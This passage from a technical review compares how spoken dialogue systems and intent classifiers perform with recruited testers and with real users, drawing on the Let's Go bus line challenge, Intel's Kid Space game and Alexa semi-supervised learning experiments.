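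In 2010 Carnegie Mellon invited other research groups to build systems for the bus line. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) report the results in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*. Four systems were first tested in a control test, where most of the callers were speech researchers from around the world. A web page gave them scenarios, mainly in pictures, and each caller spoke to every system twice. One system, a graduate student's class project, had connection problems and was not used in the public test. The other three, which the paper calls SYS1, SYS3 and SYS4 to avoid naming their makers, then took turns answering calls from the public in July and August.

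Each system received 75 to 91 control calls and 430 to 670 live calls in which the caller spoke. People transcribed all the calls and judged whether the answer was correct, so "completion" is a stricter measure here than in Ai and colleagues' study.

| | SYS1 | SYS3 | SYS4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn, control | 2.87 | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| Words per turn, live | 2.15 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Word error rate, control | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
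| Word error rate, live | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Completion, control (standard error) | 64.9% (5.0) | 89.4% (3.6) | 74.6% (4.8) |
| Completion, live (standard error) | 60.3% (1.9) | 64.6% (2.3) | 71.9% (1.7) |

Completion fell for all three systems when the public called, but only SYS3's drop is clearly larger than its standard error. SYS3 lost 24.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.3. SYS1 lost 4.6 points and SYS4 lost 2.7, each with a standard error of about 5, so the true loss for either could be zero or more than 10 points. The control test had too few calls to measure these two losses more precisely.

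In the control test, SYS3 was the best system by 15 points, but SYS4 beat it by 7 points with the public. Each difference is about two and a half times its standard error. A team that chose a system for the bus line using the control test would probably have picked SYS3, even though SYS4 worked better for the public.

Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in live completion rates to speech recognition. In both tests, calls with more misheard words were less likely to succeed, and the relationship was similar for all the systems. SYS3 and SYS4 had almost the same word error rate with the researchers, but SYS3's rose by 14.6 points with the public and SYS4's by 8.2. SYS4 asked for one detail at a time, which probably kept callers' answers predictable. Speech researchers may have spoken in a way that was easy to recognise whatever they were asked, so the control test may have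 understated the benefit of SYS4's approach. SYS3 also asked callers to confirm details less often than any other system. Its calls were the shortest, at 80 seconds, but callers had fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Turns were 19% to 28% shorter when members of the public called, and shorter turns give a classifier less evidence. Turn length also varied less. For SYS1, the standard deviation fell from 2.84 words to 1.03, so the long sentences that some researchers spoke had nearly disappeared.

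Overall completion conceals a large change in how calls failed. Black and colleagues' counts make it possible to work out what share of all calls ended in each kind of failure:

| | SYS1 control | SYS1 live | SYS3 control | SYS3 live | SYS4 control | SYS4 live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 3.3% | 18.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| Wrongly told that there was no bus or no information | 5.5% | 13.9% | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% |
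| Wrong timetable information | 26.3% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 6.0% |

Every system gave wrong timetable information less often to the public than to recruited callers, but the other two kinds of failure became more common. One likely reason is that people who need a bus correct a misheard stop or hang up, whereas someone testing a system lets the call run to the end. Most of the researchers also did not know Pittsburgh, so a wrong street name would not have seemed odd to them. The false "no bus" answers probably came from misheard stops and routes that did not fit together. For SYS1 and SYS4, the increases and decreases in failures nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at completion might have thought that little had changed.

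### Other recruited callers and other systems

Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues (2011), in *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, tested three variants of a restaurant guide with 140 crowd workers and with 17 people recruited in Cambridge. Despite the title, everyone was paid and had an assigned task. The best variant succeeded in 55.9% of the crowd workers' calls and 55.7% of the Cambridge calls, and in both groups it did significantly better than one of the other two. This agreement suggests that crowd workers can replace local recruits, but it doesn't show that either group can replace callers who actually want a restaurant. SYS3's results on the bus line are a reason to doubt that they can.

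The Cambridge study shows that unsuitable training data can cause many of a recogniser's errors. Word error rates were 54% and 57%, largely because the acoustic model had been trained on high-quality audio rather than telephone speech. After the researchers retrained the acoustic and language models on the trial's own recordings, the rate fell to about 20%. But when the Let's Go team retrained its acoustic models on a month of real calls, recognition barely improved, and the researchers suspected that their models were too simple for the task.

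A study of a second bus timetable service gives some support to Ai and colleagues' findings. In *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006) compared usability tests with 30 months of real use. Help requests, interruptions, rejected utterances, silences and requests to repeat all differed significantly, and explicit requests to quit differed by 65% to 3%. According to Ai and colleagues, repeat requests were much less common in real use. Turunen and colleagues also found that the first period of real use differed from later use. Data from a launch month may therefore poorly predict use over the following year. Practice may also explain some of the difference between recruited subjects and the public, since recruited subjects are nearly always beginners, while commuters may have called many times.

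More recent data come from a cooking and do-it-yourself assistant that was available to Alexa users across the United States. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) compared 30,000 of the assistant's conversations with crowdsourced ones about the same kinds of tasks. Real utterances averaged 2.9 words and crowdsourced ones 12.8. Complex actions, such as asking a question or replacing an ingredient, made up 8.8% of real interactions and 47.5% of crowdsourced ones. About 17% of real interactions, but almost none of the crowdsourced ones, included behaviour the researchers classed as uncooperative, such as unclear, out-of-scope and sensitive requests. The true share among real users was probably higher, because the researchers had already removed sessions in which more than a tenth of the turns were unrelated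 to the assistant's functions.

The two sets of conversations did not come from the same system, which matters for the size of the gap. Crowdsourced utterances were more than four times as long as real ones, whereas the control callers' turns on the bus line were at most 40% longer than the public's. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that having people speak to a working system removes much of the difference in length, even if those people are paid.

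### From completed calls to correct labels

None of these comparisons measures the accuracy of an intent classifier with both groups of callers. They measure whether calls succeed, and a caller who is misunderstood can usually try again. Suppose a system needs three details, understands each attempt with probability $a$, and the caller makes up to $k$ attempts at each detail. If the attempts are independent, the probability of completing the call is

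$$C = \left(1-(1-a)^k\right)^3$$

| Attempts per detail | Completion at $a = 80\%$ | Completion at $a = 60\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 22% |
| Two | 88% | 59% |
| Three | 98% | 82% |

A 20-point fall in understanding lowers completion by 16 points if callers make up to three attempts, and by 29 points if they make up to two. Completion can also fall when understanding stays the same. At $a = 80\%$, it drops from 98% to 88% if callers give up after two attempts instead of three. Real callers made shorter calls in both studies of the bus line, so impatience may well explain part of the gap. But a call can also end early because the bus has arrived, which the logs record as a failure.

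In a live experiment on Let's Go, the opening question strongly affected how often the system understood the first reply, but not how often calls were completed. The team answered about 3,000 calls in August and September 2005, using three different opening questions. The system could extract nothing from 52.9% of first replies to "What can I do for you?", compared with 32.2% for "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?" Completion was 51.5% with the open question and 54.9% with the narrower one, a difference that was not statistically significant. After failing to understand a caller twice, the system asked the narrower question anyway, so most callers could recover. The open question also drew longer replies, averaging 2.8 seconds instead of 1.7. Longer utterances are therefore not always easier to understand if the extra words also make them less predictable.

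Some calls fail for reasons unrelated to labels. Raux and colleagues listened to 102 dialogues from the line's first year and found at least one turn-taking failure in 85% of them. In the most common kind, the system interrupted itself because it mistook a noise or an "uh-huh" for an attempt to speak. About 10% of the dialogues, or roughly a fifth of those that failed, broke down mainly because of turn-taking problems.

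Newer systems may be even better at recovering. PolyAI, which sells voice agents, analysed more than 100,000 turns from its customers' calls. *Is word error rate just a vanity metric?* reports that task success barely changed as the number of meaning-changing recognition errors grew, because agents built on large language models asked for clarification. In the first year of Let's Go, by contrast, task success fell almost linearly as the word error rate rose. PolyAI has a commercial interest in the finding, but if it is right, call completion is an even poorer measure of misunderstood utterances in 2026 than it was in 2007.

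The comparisons also cannot show which difference between the callers caused the drop in performance. Real callers had their own reasons for phoning, noisier surroundings, worse phone lines in some cases, and more experience of Pittsburgh's buses than the speech researchers in the control test. Because these differences occurred together, separating their effects would require intermediate groups, such as subjects who carry out assigned tasks from a busy street, or regular passengers who make their own enquiries from a quiet room. Of the 15 laboratory experiments that Ai and colleagues surveyed, only two had subjects call from outside the laboratory.

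## A children's learning game tested at school and at home

Intel's studies of its Kid Space learning game measured the accuracy of an intent classifier directly, whereas the bus line comparisons measured completed calls. The classifier was tested first on sentences that the designers wrote and then on what people said during play. On human transcripts from a school, its F1 score was about 7 points lower than on the designers' sentences. With children at home, it was 4.6 points lower. When a speech recogniser supplied the text instead of a human transcriber, the scores dropped by a further 13 to 18 points.

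### The game and the recordings

In the school version of Kid Space, an animated teddy bear named Oscar appears on a wall and asks children aged five to eight for help. In the Planting game, they make a number Oscar gives them by placing flower pots against the wall, with large pots for tens and small pots for ones. In the Watering game, they solve a number puzzle and touch the answer on a grid. Two children play together while an adult facilitator explains the rules and helps them.

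Each game has its own classifier, with 14 intents for Planting and 13 for Watering. Some intents, such as "affirm" and "deny", would suit almost any dialogue system, but others make sense only at one point in the script. Early in the Planting game, Oscar asks what would make the meadow look nicer. The expected reply, "flowers", is labeled "answer-flowers". A sensible but unexpected reply, such as "trees" or "butterflies", is labeled "answer-valid", and a reply that makes no sense is labeled "answer-invalid".

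The designers prepared 1,927 sentences for Planting and 2,115 for Watering, and tried the games in the laboratory with five children and one adult. The school recordings came later, from 12 children and two adults in a classroom. People transcribed these recordings and labelled every utterance, and the researchers used them only for testing.

Intel's papers call the school and home sessions deployments, but they were research sessions with volunteers. According to *Kid Space*, an article by Aslan and Durham on Intel's website, the early school prototype relied heavily on a human who controlled Oscar behind the scenes, and the home sessions also used this Wizard-of-Oz method. In a study of how parents and children responded to the home version, Aslan, Durham and colleagues (2024) suggest adding a dialogue system to reduce the need for the operator. The published accuracy figures therefore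 probably come from running the classifier on the recordings afterwards. Children have little reason to repeat themselves or complain if Oscar rarely misunderstands them. Without an operator, the game would probably record more repetitions and complaints, which might be harder to classify.

### A better classifier loses its lead

The researchers preferred a classifier called DIET (Dual Intent and Entity Transformer). It represents each utterance with a list of numbers from a pretrained language model and a record of the words and word fragments the utterance contains. A small neural network with two transformer layers combines these into a single list of numbers, which DIET uses to score each intent in nearly the same way as the common design described earlier. DIET can also extract details from the utterance, such as a number or a colour.

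Okur and colleagues compared DIET with their own earlier classifier, using two pretrained models. BERT is a general model trained on Wikipedia and books, while ConveRT, the small encoder built for dialogue, was trained on sources such as Reddit conversations. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which here equals accuracy, and those on designers' sentences come from tenfold cross-validation.

| Classifier | Planting, designers' sentences | Planting, school | Watering, designers' sentences | Watering, school |
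|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier with BERT | 90.5 | 85.1 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| DIET with BERT | 94.0 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| DIET with ConveRT | 95.9 | 89.0 | 97.7 | 90.6 |

The best classifier's error rate rose by 6.9 points in Planting, from 4.1% to 11.0%, and by 7.1 points in Watering, from 2.3% to 9.4%. In Watering, this was an increase from about one mistake in 43 utterances to about one in 11.

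DIET with ConveRT also lost some of its lead over the earlier classifier on the school recordings. In Planting, the lead fell from 5.4 points in cross-validation to 3.9. In Watering, it fell from 5.3 points to 0.5, which is less than the variation between training runs. DIET with BERT led the earlier classifier by 4 points in Watering in cross-validation but fell slightly behind it on the school recordings. The ranking also changed on the bus line, where the system that did best with recruited callers was not the best with the public.

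Okur and colleagues suggest that the earlier classifier held up well in Watering because it had about 10% more training sentences than in Planting and fewer intents to choose from. That may explain why it did better in one game than in the other, but DIET had the same advantages, so they don't explain the difference between the classifiers. DIET may have learned the designers' phrasing more thoroughly, which would help in cross-validation, where the same designers wrote the test sentences, but much less with children. This explanation cannot be confirmed from the published scores.

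A language model trained on mathematics did not help. In a later paper, Okur and colleagues combined DIET with two versions of MathBERT, which is BERT trained further on mathematics textbooks, course materials and research abstracts. On the school recordings, these scored 84.5 and 85.2 in Planting, below ordinary BERT. The researchers point out that much of the speech in the game is conversational, and that the arithmetic is far simpler than most of MathBERT's training text.

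Results on the designers' sentences can also mislead when the training data is improved. Okur, Sahay and Nachman (2022), in *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System*, used a language model to paraphrase the prepared sentences and raised the F1 score from 95.6 to 99.4. Their more successful approach kept only paraphrases that an existing classifier already labelled correctly, which removes bad paraphrases but also favours sentences that are easy to classify. A score of 99.4 leaves almost no errors to correct, so the designers' sentences could no longer be used to tell whether further changes would help with children. The similar classifier tested at the school, without the paraphrases, was wrong about one time in ten.

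### What changed at the school

For the Planting game, the two sets of data contain nearly the same amount of text, which makes them easier to compare than most.

| Planting game | Designers' sentences | School utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 1,927 | 2,173 |
| Total words | 10,141 | 10,433 |
| Different words | 1,314 | 772 |
| Words per utterance | 5.26 | 4.80 |
| Longest utterance, in words | 74 | 45 |
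| Intents that occur | 14 | 12 |
| Share of out-of-scope | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Share of "counting" | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| Share of "affirm" | 7.5% | 17.0% |
| Share of "deny" | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of all other intents | 35.5% | 7.5% |

The vocabulary shrank by 41%, although the school data contain slightly more words in total. People at the school did not use most of the variety the designers had added. Okur and colleagues do not give the rate of unseen words, which would be more informative than vocabulary size.

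Utterances were only 9% shorter on average. The average includes the adults' utterances, and adults' explanations tend to be longer than a child's "yes" or "five", so the children's utterances probably averaged fewer than 4.80 words.

The adults' behaviour also helps explain why the share of out-of-scope utterances rose so much. The system listens all the time and is supposed to label speech between people as out-of-scope unless it fits another intent, such as "counting". In the laboratory sessions, the adult was a researcher who encouraged the children to talk to Oscar. At the school, the facilitator was talkative, and some children preferred talking to the facilitator rather than the bear. The classifier therefore often had to recognise speech that was not addressed to the system. The designers had expected some of this and had written 555 out-of-scope sentences for Planting, but they could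 hardly predict what an adult and two children would say to each other over several sessions.

This makes the result depend heavily on a few people. The 2,173 utterances came from 14 people, one of whom talked a lot, so the uncertainty in the 89% score is larger than the standard error of about 0.7 points that independent utterances would give. A facilitator who talked less, or who kept directing the children back to Oscar, might have produced a different mix of intents and a different score.

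Two intents, "answer-invalid" and "next-step", never occurred at the school in either game, though together they account for about 6% of the prepared sentences in each. Designers had included "next-step" so that players could skip an activity if the equipment failed. The classifier could still assign either intent to a school utterance, and it would be wrong whenever it did. When someone in the Watering game asked "next one?", meaning the next number, the classifier labeled it "next-step" instead of "ask-number".

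The school test sets for the two games probably contain mostly the same utterances. Both have 1,005 out-of-scope utterances, along with 581 of "counting", 370 of "affirm", 54 of "deny", 15 of "oscar-understand" and 11 of "everyone-understand". So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers probably pooled the utterances for these intents and used them in both sets. If so, the sets share 2,036 utterances, which is 94% of the Planting set and 96% of the Watering set. The similar losses of 6.9 and 7.1 points would then add little evidence that a third game or another school would give a similar figure.

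### Three mislabelled utterances

Okur and colleagues print a selection of the classifier's errors. Three of them show how ordinary words can lead to a wrong label.

In the Planting game, somebody said "thirteen flowers!" and the classifier chose "answer-flowers" instead of the correct intent, "counting". The word "flowers" was probably strong evidence for "answer-flowers" in the designers' sentences, because it is the reply that Oscar's early question is meant to draw. During play, people also mention flowers while they count them. The change in intent mix made the problem worse, because "counting" was about four times as common as "answer-flowers" in the designers' sentences but 45 times as common at the school. The classifier would have chosen "counting" with the correction for a new intent mix described earlier, unless it had rated "answer-flowers" at least 12 times as probable as "counting".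 The developers could not have applied this correction before the school sessions, because they did not yet know the mix.

Another utterance was "yeah totally! do you wanna plant some next to him?" The annotators labelled it "affirm" because it begins with a yes. The classifier labelled it "intro-game", an intent meant for the facilitator's explanations, and the second part does sound like a facilitator guiding the children. Both labels describe part of the utterance, but the system allows only one. Designers writing a sentence for "affirm" have no reason to add a question to someone else, so a classifier trained on their sentences has few examples of such mixtures to learn from.

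The third utterance, "okay so what do we need to start with?", was out-of-scope because the speaker was talking to another person in the room, but the classifier labeled it "help-affirm". More training sentences would help only a little, since the same words could reasonably be said to Oscar. The system would need other information to tell who was being addressed, such as where the speaker was looking. Okur and colleagues found that most of the errors came from conversations between people.

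Some of the annotators' labels are debatable. They labelled "okay so how many more do you think we need?" as "counting", but the classifier predicted "ask-number". Many people who saw only the text would probably choose "ask-number" too. The annotators may have known that the facilitator was prompting the children to count, but the classifier had only the words. At least a few of the measured errors therefore depend on how the annotators separated the two intents, and collecting more realistic wording would not remove them.

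### How much of the loss came from the intent mix

Four intents (out-of-scope, "counting", "affirm" and "deny") rose from 64% of the designers' Planting sentences to 92% of the school utterances. The decomposition from the theory section shows what this change could do to accuracy by itself. As a simplification, suppose that the classifier had the same laboratory recall $r_c$ for each of the four common intents and the same recall $r_o$ for each of the other ten. The intent-mix part of the change in accuracy is then

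$$(0.925 - 0.645)\,(r_c - r_o) = 0.28\,(r_c - r_o)$$

Okur and colleagues don't publish recall for individual intents, so this example uses invented values. If recall were 97% for the common intents and 90% for the others, laboratory accuracy would be 94.5%, close to the published 95.9%. The school's intent mix alone would raise it to 96.5%, because people there mostly expressed intents that the classifier recognised well. Published accuracy instead fell by 6.9 points. If the mix had helped by 2 points, lower recall within intents would have reduced accuracy by about 9 points, so the published drop would understate how much worse the classifier had become at recognising individual intents.

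Out-of-scope may instead have had lower laboratory recall than a narrow intent such as "answer-flowers", because it is a miscellaneous class with no typical wording. In that case, the increase in out-of-scope utterances would have reduced accuracy even if nothing else had changed.

The published laboratory score limits how large either effect can be. If the classifier had recognised the ten other intents perfectly, its recall for the four common ones would have been 93.6%, for an overall score of 95.9%. The new mix of intents would then lower accuracy by 1.8 points. If it had recognised the common intents perfectly, its recall for the others would have been 88.4%, and the new mix would raise accuracy by about 3.3 points. Under the two-group simplification, lower recall within intents therefore reduced accuracy by about 5 to 10 points. The true range is wider, since recall surely varied within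 each group, but the change in mix is unlikely to explain most of the loss.

The intents with the largest drops do not explain most of the lost accuracy either. In Planting, performance fell by 20 points or more for "answer-valid", "help-affirm", "ask-number", "answer-flowers" and "intro-game". All five depend on the game's script, while general intents such as "affirm" and "deny" dropped less. But the five make up only 130 of the 2,173 school utterances, or 6%, so even a 50-point drop in recall for all of them would have lowered overall accuracy by only 3 points. An 11% error rate means about 239 errors, so at least 109 involved other intents, nearly all of them among the common four. Because out-of-scope makes up 46% of utterances, an 8-point drop in its recall would lower overall accuracy by 3.7 points, more than a collapse in a rare intent would.

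Errors on common intents can also make rare intents look worse than they are. The Watering recordings contain only six utterances of "answer-valid". The printed errors include two out-of-scope utterances, "the ground" and "timber what", which the classifier labelled "answer-valid". Even if it recognised all six real cases, these two mistakes would reduce precision to 75% and F1 to 0.86. With so few examples, the 20-point drops for the rarest intents are very uncertain.

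Okur and colleagues do not report macro-averaged F1, which would give every intent equal weight. If their figures for individual intents are F1 scores, five drops of at least 20 points among the 12 intents that occurred would lower the Planting average by at least 8 points, unless other intents improved. Macro-averaged F1 may be more relevant to a teacher than accuracy, because the rare intents include the replies that move the game forward, while a mistake on an overheard remark may have no effect if Oscar stays quiet.

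### Shorter utterances at home

The home version replaced the projected wall with a laptop and a play mat with objects for counting. It used the laptop's built-in microphone and camera. Twelve second-grade pupils tried it with their parents. Okur and colleagues again trained a classifier on prepared sentences and tested it on human transcripts of the sessions. The F1 score fell 4.6 points, from 98.8 on the prepared data to 94.2 on the transcripts.

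Utterances at home were much shorter than at the school, averaging 2.30 words, about half the length of the prepared sentences. The number of different words fell from 702 to 149, but the home recordings contained only about a tenth as much text.

The classifier lost less accuracy at home than at school, even though the home utterances were shorter. One explanation, based on the theory, is that length matters less when the few words carry strong evidence. In a counting game, "five" nearly always means that somebody is counting. Another likely reason is that the home sessions had no second pupil or talkative facilitator, so there may have been fewer conversations for the classifier to mistake for replies. The games, prepared sentences and children also differed, and no comparison separates these effects.

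In the home study, the researchers also tried adding field data from other children to the training sentences. This raised the F1 score on the home recordings from 94.2 to 96.5, recovering half of the loss, even though the home recordings amounted to only about a tenth as much text as the prepared sentences. The added speech brought in a more realistic mix of intents, typical wording and the annotators' labelling habits together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

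The remaining 2.3-point difference may reflect the small sample of twelve children, rather than each child speaking in a unique way. More recordings might have narrowed it further. The score of 98.8 may also be too high a target, because designers tend to write similar sentences for the same intent.

### When a machine writes the transcript

Every test so far has used transcripts that people typed from the recordings. A working system has to use a speech recogniser instead, and that change reduced accuracy far more than the change from designers' sentences to people's actual words.

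| | Recogniser | F1 on human transcripts | F1 on the recogniser's transcripts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, Planting | Google Cloud | 91.8 | 75.8 | 16.0 |
| School, Watering | Google Cloud | 97.4 | 84.7 | 12.7 |
| Home | Whisper-medium | 94.2 | 76.5 | 17.7 |

For the school rows, Okur and colleagues used Google's commercial recogniser, which had a word error rate of about 30% with small microphones clipped to the speakers' clothes. The researchers would have preferred less intrusive microphones placed around the classroom, but recognition was too poor even with the clip-on ones. The home result comes from the medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's family of open-source recognisers. Newer recognisers may well make fewer mistakes with children's speech.

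The home score of 76.5 excludes speech that the system failed to detect. Including it lowers the score to 73.1. The total drop from 98.8 is therefore 25.7 points, of which the children's different way of speaking accounts for 4.6, misheard words for 17.7 and missed speech for 3.4. A developer who tested the classifier only on human transcripts would have found only the 4.6-point drop, less than a fifth of the total.

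The school rows come from smaller test sets than before, with 588 utterances for Planting and 664 for Watering. With human transcripts, the Watering classifier scored 97.4 on its smaller set, almost the same as its 97.7 in cross-validation. It had scored only 90.6 on the full set of 2,122 utterances, so the choice of test utterances made about as much difference as the move from the laboratory to the school. The researchers do not say how they chose the smaller sets. They may have removed much of the speech between people, or kept only speech from the game in question. Either would make the task easier and would suggest that the children's replies to Oscar were not the main difficulty.

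Short replies are especially vulnerable to recognition errors. At the school, the recogniser transcribed "five" as "bye", and the classifier chose "goodbye", the correct intent for "bye", instead of "counting". At home, Google's recogniser and all three sizes of Whisper that Okur and colleagues tested made the same mistake, so switching recognisers would not reliably fix it. The two words share a vowel, and a young child may pronounce the consonants of "five" unclearly.

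Other numbers also became ordinary words. "Six" turned into "snakes", "twelve" into "towel" and "nine" into "nah", which the classifier labelled a refusal. Of the 15 misrecognised school utterances printed, 12 were examples of "counting". The researchers chose these to illustrate the problem, so the proportion may be lower among all the errors, but numbers are central to a game about arithmetic. One remedy they propose is to give the classifier several of the recogniser's guesses instead of only the first, since "five" may well be the second.

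A wrong intent did not always lead to a wrong reply. The researchers also tested the component that chooses Oscar's next response, on 209 responses in Planting and 403 in Watering. With correct intents, its F1 score was 0.89 in Planting and 0.93 in Watering. With intents predicted from the recogniser's text, it fell to 0.82 and 0.89. Recognition and intent errors together lowered the score by 7 and 4 points, whereas recognition errors alone had lowered intent scores on the same sessions by 17 and 11 points. The component also uses earlier turns and events detected by the cameras and the touch-sensitive wall. If a child says "five" and touches the number 5, the touch can make up for a misheard word. A telephone system has no cameras or touch sensors, so the same errors would probably affect its replies more.

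### Later Kid Space studies

Two workshop papers return to the home version of the game without adding a new group of children: *Spoken Language Understanding Evaluations for Home-Based Basic Math Learning* (Okur, Sahay and Nachman, 2023) and *Assessing Spoken Language Understanding Pipeline of a Multimodal Dialogue System* (Okur, Fuentes Alba and colleagues).

Later work at a school involved new children but concentrated on education. In a separate study, Aslan, Durham and colleagues (2024) tested the game with 14 pupils and three educators and found a learning gain of 24%. *Intel Labs' Kid Space Conversational AI Facilitates Collaborative Problem-Solving Among Students* (Aslan, Alyuz and Sharma) describes the project's final study, also with 14 first-grade pupils, in which an instructional assistant asked questions, gave hints and encouraged the pair to work together. Because an adult is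 there to help, children can learn a good deal in such sessions even when the classifier makes mistakes, so the gains are weak evidence of its accuracy.

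## Experiments that change the training sentences

The results from the bus line and Kid Space could not separate the loss caused by the intent mix from the loss caused by the wording. Researchers can separate the two by training the same kind of classifier on different sets of sentences and testing every version on the same utterances. In one experiment, a skewed intent mix lowered accuracy by 10 points. In another, accuracy rose by 8 points when crowd workers paraphrased queries from a banking assistant's test set instead of sentences that engineers had made up.

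### A skewed mix of intents

In *The impact of intent distribution mismatch on semi-supervised spoken language understanding*, Gaspers, Do and colleagues used ATIS, a collection of requests for flight information that recruited subjects made in the early 1990s. The researchers, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, kept the labels on only 10% of the training sentences. They chose the 10% at random to make a representative labelled set. To make a skewed set of the same size, they included only 5% of the sentences for three intents, one of which was "flight", by far the most common intent in ATIS, and filled the remaining places with other intents. They used the standard test set.

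The classifier reached 75.9% accuracy with the representative set and 66.2% with the skewed one. With labels on all the training sentences, it reached 97.7%, so having few labels lowered accuracy about twice as much as having the wrong mix.

The 9.7-point loss probably has two causes. The skewed set had the wrong proportions of intents, and it had only about half as many examples of how people ask for flights. Reweighting for a new intent mix could correct the proportions but not supply the missing wordings. It can also make a cautious system less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a test with 30% out-of-scope requests in which reweighting raised the precision of the answers a system accepted from 75% to 94%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of the requests.

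### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Once a voice assistant is in use, it receives far more utterances than people can label. These utterances have the users' own intent mix, and Gaspers and colleagues tried to exploit that with machine-made labels:

1. They trained a classifier, the teacher, on the small labelled set.
2. The teacher labelled the unlabelled utterances.
3. They kept only the labels the teacher was confident about, requiring a probability of 80% at first and 60% later.
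4. They trained a new classifier, the student, on the hand-labelled and machine-labelled utterances together.
5. The student became the next teacher, and the process started again.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 unlabelled utterances are flight requests, and a teacher trained on the skewed set recognises 70% of them. The machine-labelled data then contain 490 correct examples of "flight", so the student learns that the intent is common and sees many more ways of expressing it. Any of the other 210 flight requests that pass the confidence filter will also teach the student a wrong label.

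To limit this damage, the researchers also tried a student with two output parts on top of one shared language model. The main part, which makes the final decision, learned only from the hand-labelled sentences. An auxiliary part, which the researchers discarded after training, learned only from the machine-labelled ones. Both parts updated the shared model, so it could adapt to the wording of the traffic, but the wrong labels never directly trained the main part.

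| Use of the machine-labelled data | Representative labelled set | Skewed labelled set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 66.2% | 9.7 |
| Added directly | 81.2% | 79.8% | 1.4 |
| Auxiliary part | 87.1% | 83.0% | 4.1 |
| Auxiliary part, labels weighted by confidence | 92.0% | 82.6% | 9.4 |

With the skewed set, both methods beat the 75.9% accuracy from training on the representative set alone. But a developer with representative labels could use the traffic as well, so the gap within each row better measures how much accuracy the skew still takes away. Adding the data directly nearly closed the gap. The auxiliary method gave higher accuracy but left a larger gap, probably because its main part still learned the proportions of the skewed set.

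Weighting each machine label by the teacher's confidence added 5 points with the representative set and nothing with the skewed one. A teacher that has seen too few flight requests may be unsure about them. If so, weighting reduces the influence of the examples the student most needs. With so few labelled sentences, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The ATIS "traffic" was training sentences with their labels removed, so it had no speech recognition errors. For a more realistic test, Gaspers and colleagues used German requests to a commercial voice assistant, with the recogniser's transcripts as unlabelled data. They had 3,937 labelled and 74,803 unlabelled utterances about music, and 1,094 labelled and 9,849 unlabelled utterances about video. Amazon does not publish the absolute accuracies, so the table gives relative gains over training on the same labelled set alone, measured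 on recognised speech.

| Use of the machine-labelled data | Music, representative | Music, skewed | Video, representative | Video, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added directly | +0.3% | +19.4% | +2.2% | +10.9% |
| Auxiliary part | +13.8% | +42.5% | +4.5% | +12.4% |

The gains were again larger with a skewed labelled set. The music classifier trained on the skewed set must have started at 70% accuracy or less, since it gained 42.5% and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The gain was 22.7% on human transcripts of the same requests. The researchers removed test utterances in which the recogniser had garbled a detail such as a song title, so the test on recognised speech was probably easier than everyday use.

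Some methods deliberately discard the mix of intents in users' requests. In *TK-KNN*, Botzer, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) warn that selecting machine labels by confidence can favour some intents, so they keep the numbers balanced across intents. This suits a benchmark with 30 test sentences for every intent, but in a deployed assistant it would remove the information that Gaspers and colleagues wanted from the traffic.

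Unlabelled traffic adds less when there are already many labels. In *Industry Scale Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Chen, Garcia and colleagues, 2021), Alexa researchers started with 50,000 labelled utterances in each of four domains and added 300,000 unlabelled ones. Simple machine labelling reduced intent errors by 1.5% to 10.5%, and the best technique they tried reduced them by up to 15%. To find traffic on the right topic, they first used a classifier trained on the labelled data. Keeping only the utterances it selected most confidently made the results worse. They suspected that this filter selects the utterances most like the labelled ones, which add the least new information.

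The same researchers also combined Alexa traffic with labelled sentences from SNIPS, a crowdsourced set of requests to a voice assistant. Simple machine labelling left accuracy at 97.4%, but two more complex techniques raised it to as much as 98.7%. The test sentences also came from SNIPS, so the experiment could not show whether real users would have noticed a difference.

Fu and Arkoudas (2021), in *Improving Natural Language Understanding Accuracy by Pre-Adapting to Live Traffic*, used unlabelled traffic. They worked with Alexa skills, which are voice applications that outside developers build, often from a short list of sample sentences. During training, a second classifier predicts whether a sentence comes from the developer or a user, and the system adjusts its representation of sentences to make this prediction harder. The intent classifier trained on the samples should then also work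 on users' utterances.

This reduced the semantic error rate, which counts wrong intents and wrong details together, by 1.85%, or by 3.8% when the researchers tuned the strength of the effect for each skill. The gains may be small because the method also hides real differences in the intent mix. If users say "stop" far more often than the samples do, the two sources can look alike only if some of the "stop" utterances resemble other intents. Garg and colleagues saw popular adaptation methods fail when the mix changed severely, and this may be a milder case of the same problem.

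### Narrow samples of each intent

A labelled set can have plenty of sentences for an intent and still miss most of the ways people express it. Li, Ramakrishna and colleagues simulated this in *Sampling bias in NLU models* (2023), using ATIS, SNIPS and TOP, a Facebook dataset of requests to an assistant. They cut each training set to 1% of its size in several ways. To simulate what they call class-dependent bias, they picked one sentence for each intent and added the sentences most similar to it, as if one person had supplied all the examples. They repeated each procedure ten times and averaged the accuracy.

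| Training data | ATIS | TOP | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 97.9% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| 1%, chosen at random | 66.5% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| 1%, similar to one typical sentence per intent | 70.6% | 73.5% | 68.5% |
| 1%, similar to one unusual sentence per intent | 72.3% | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| 1%, similar to a few sentences chosen regardless of intent | 72.2% | 72.8% | 34.4% |

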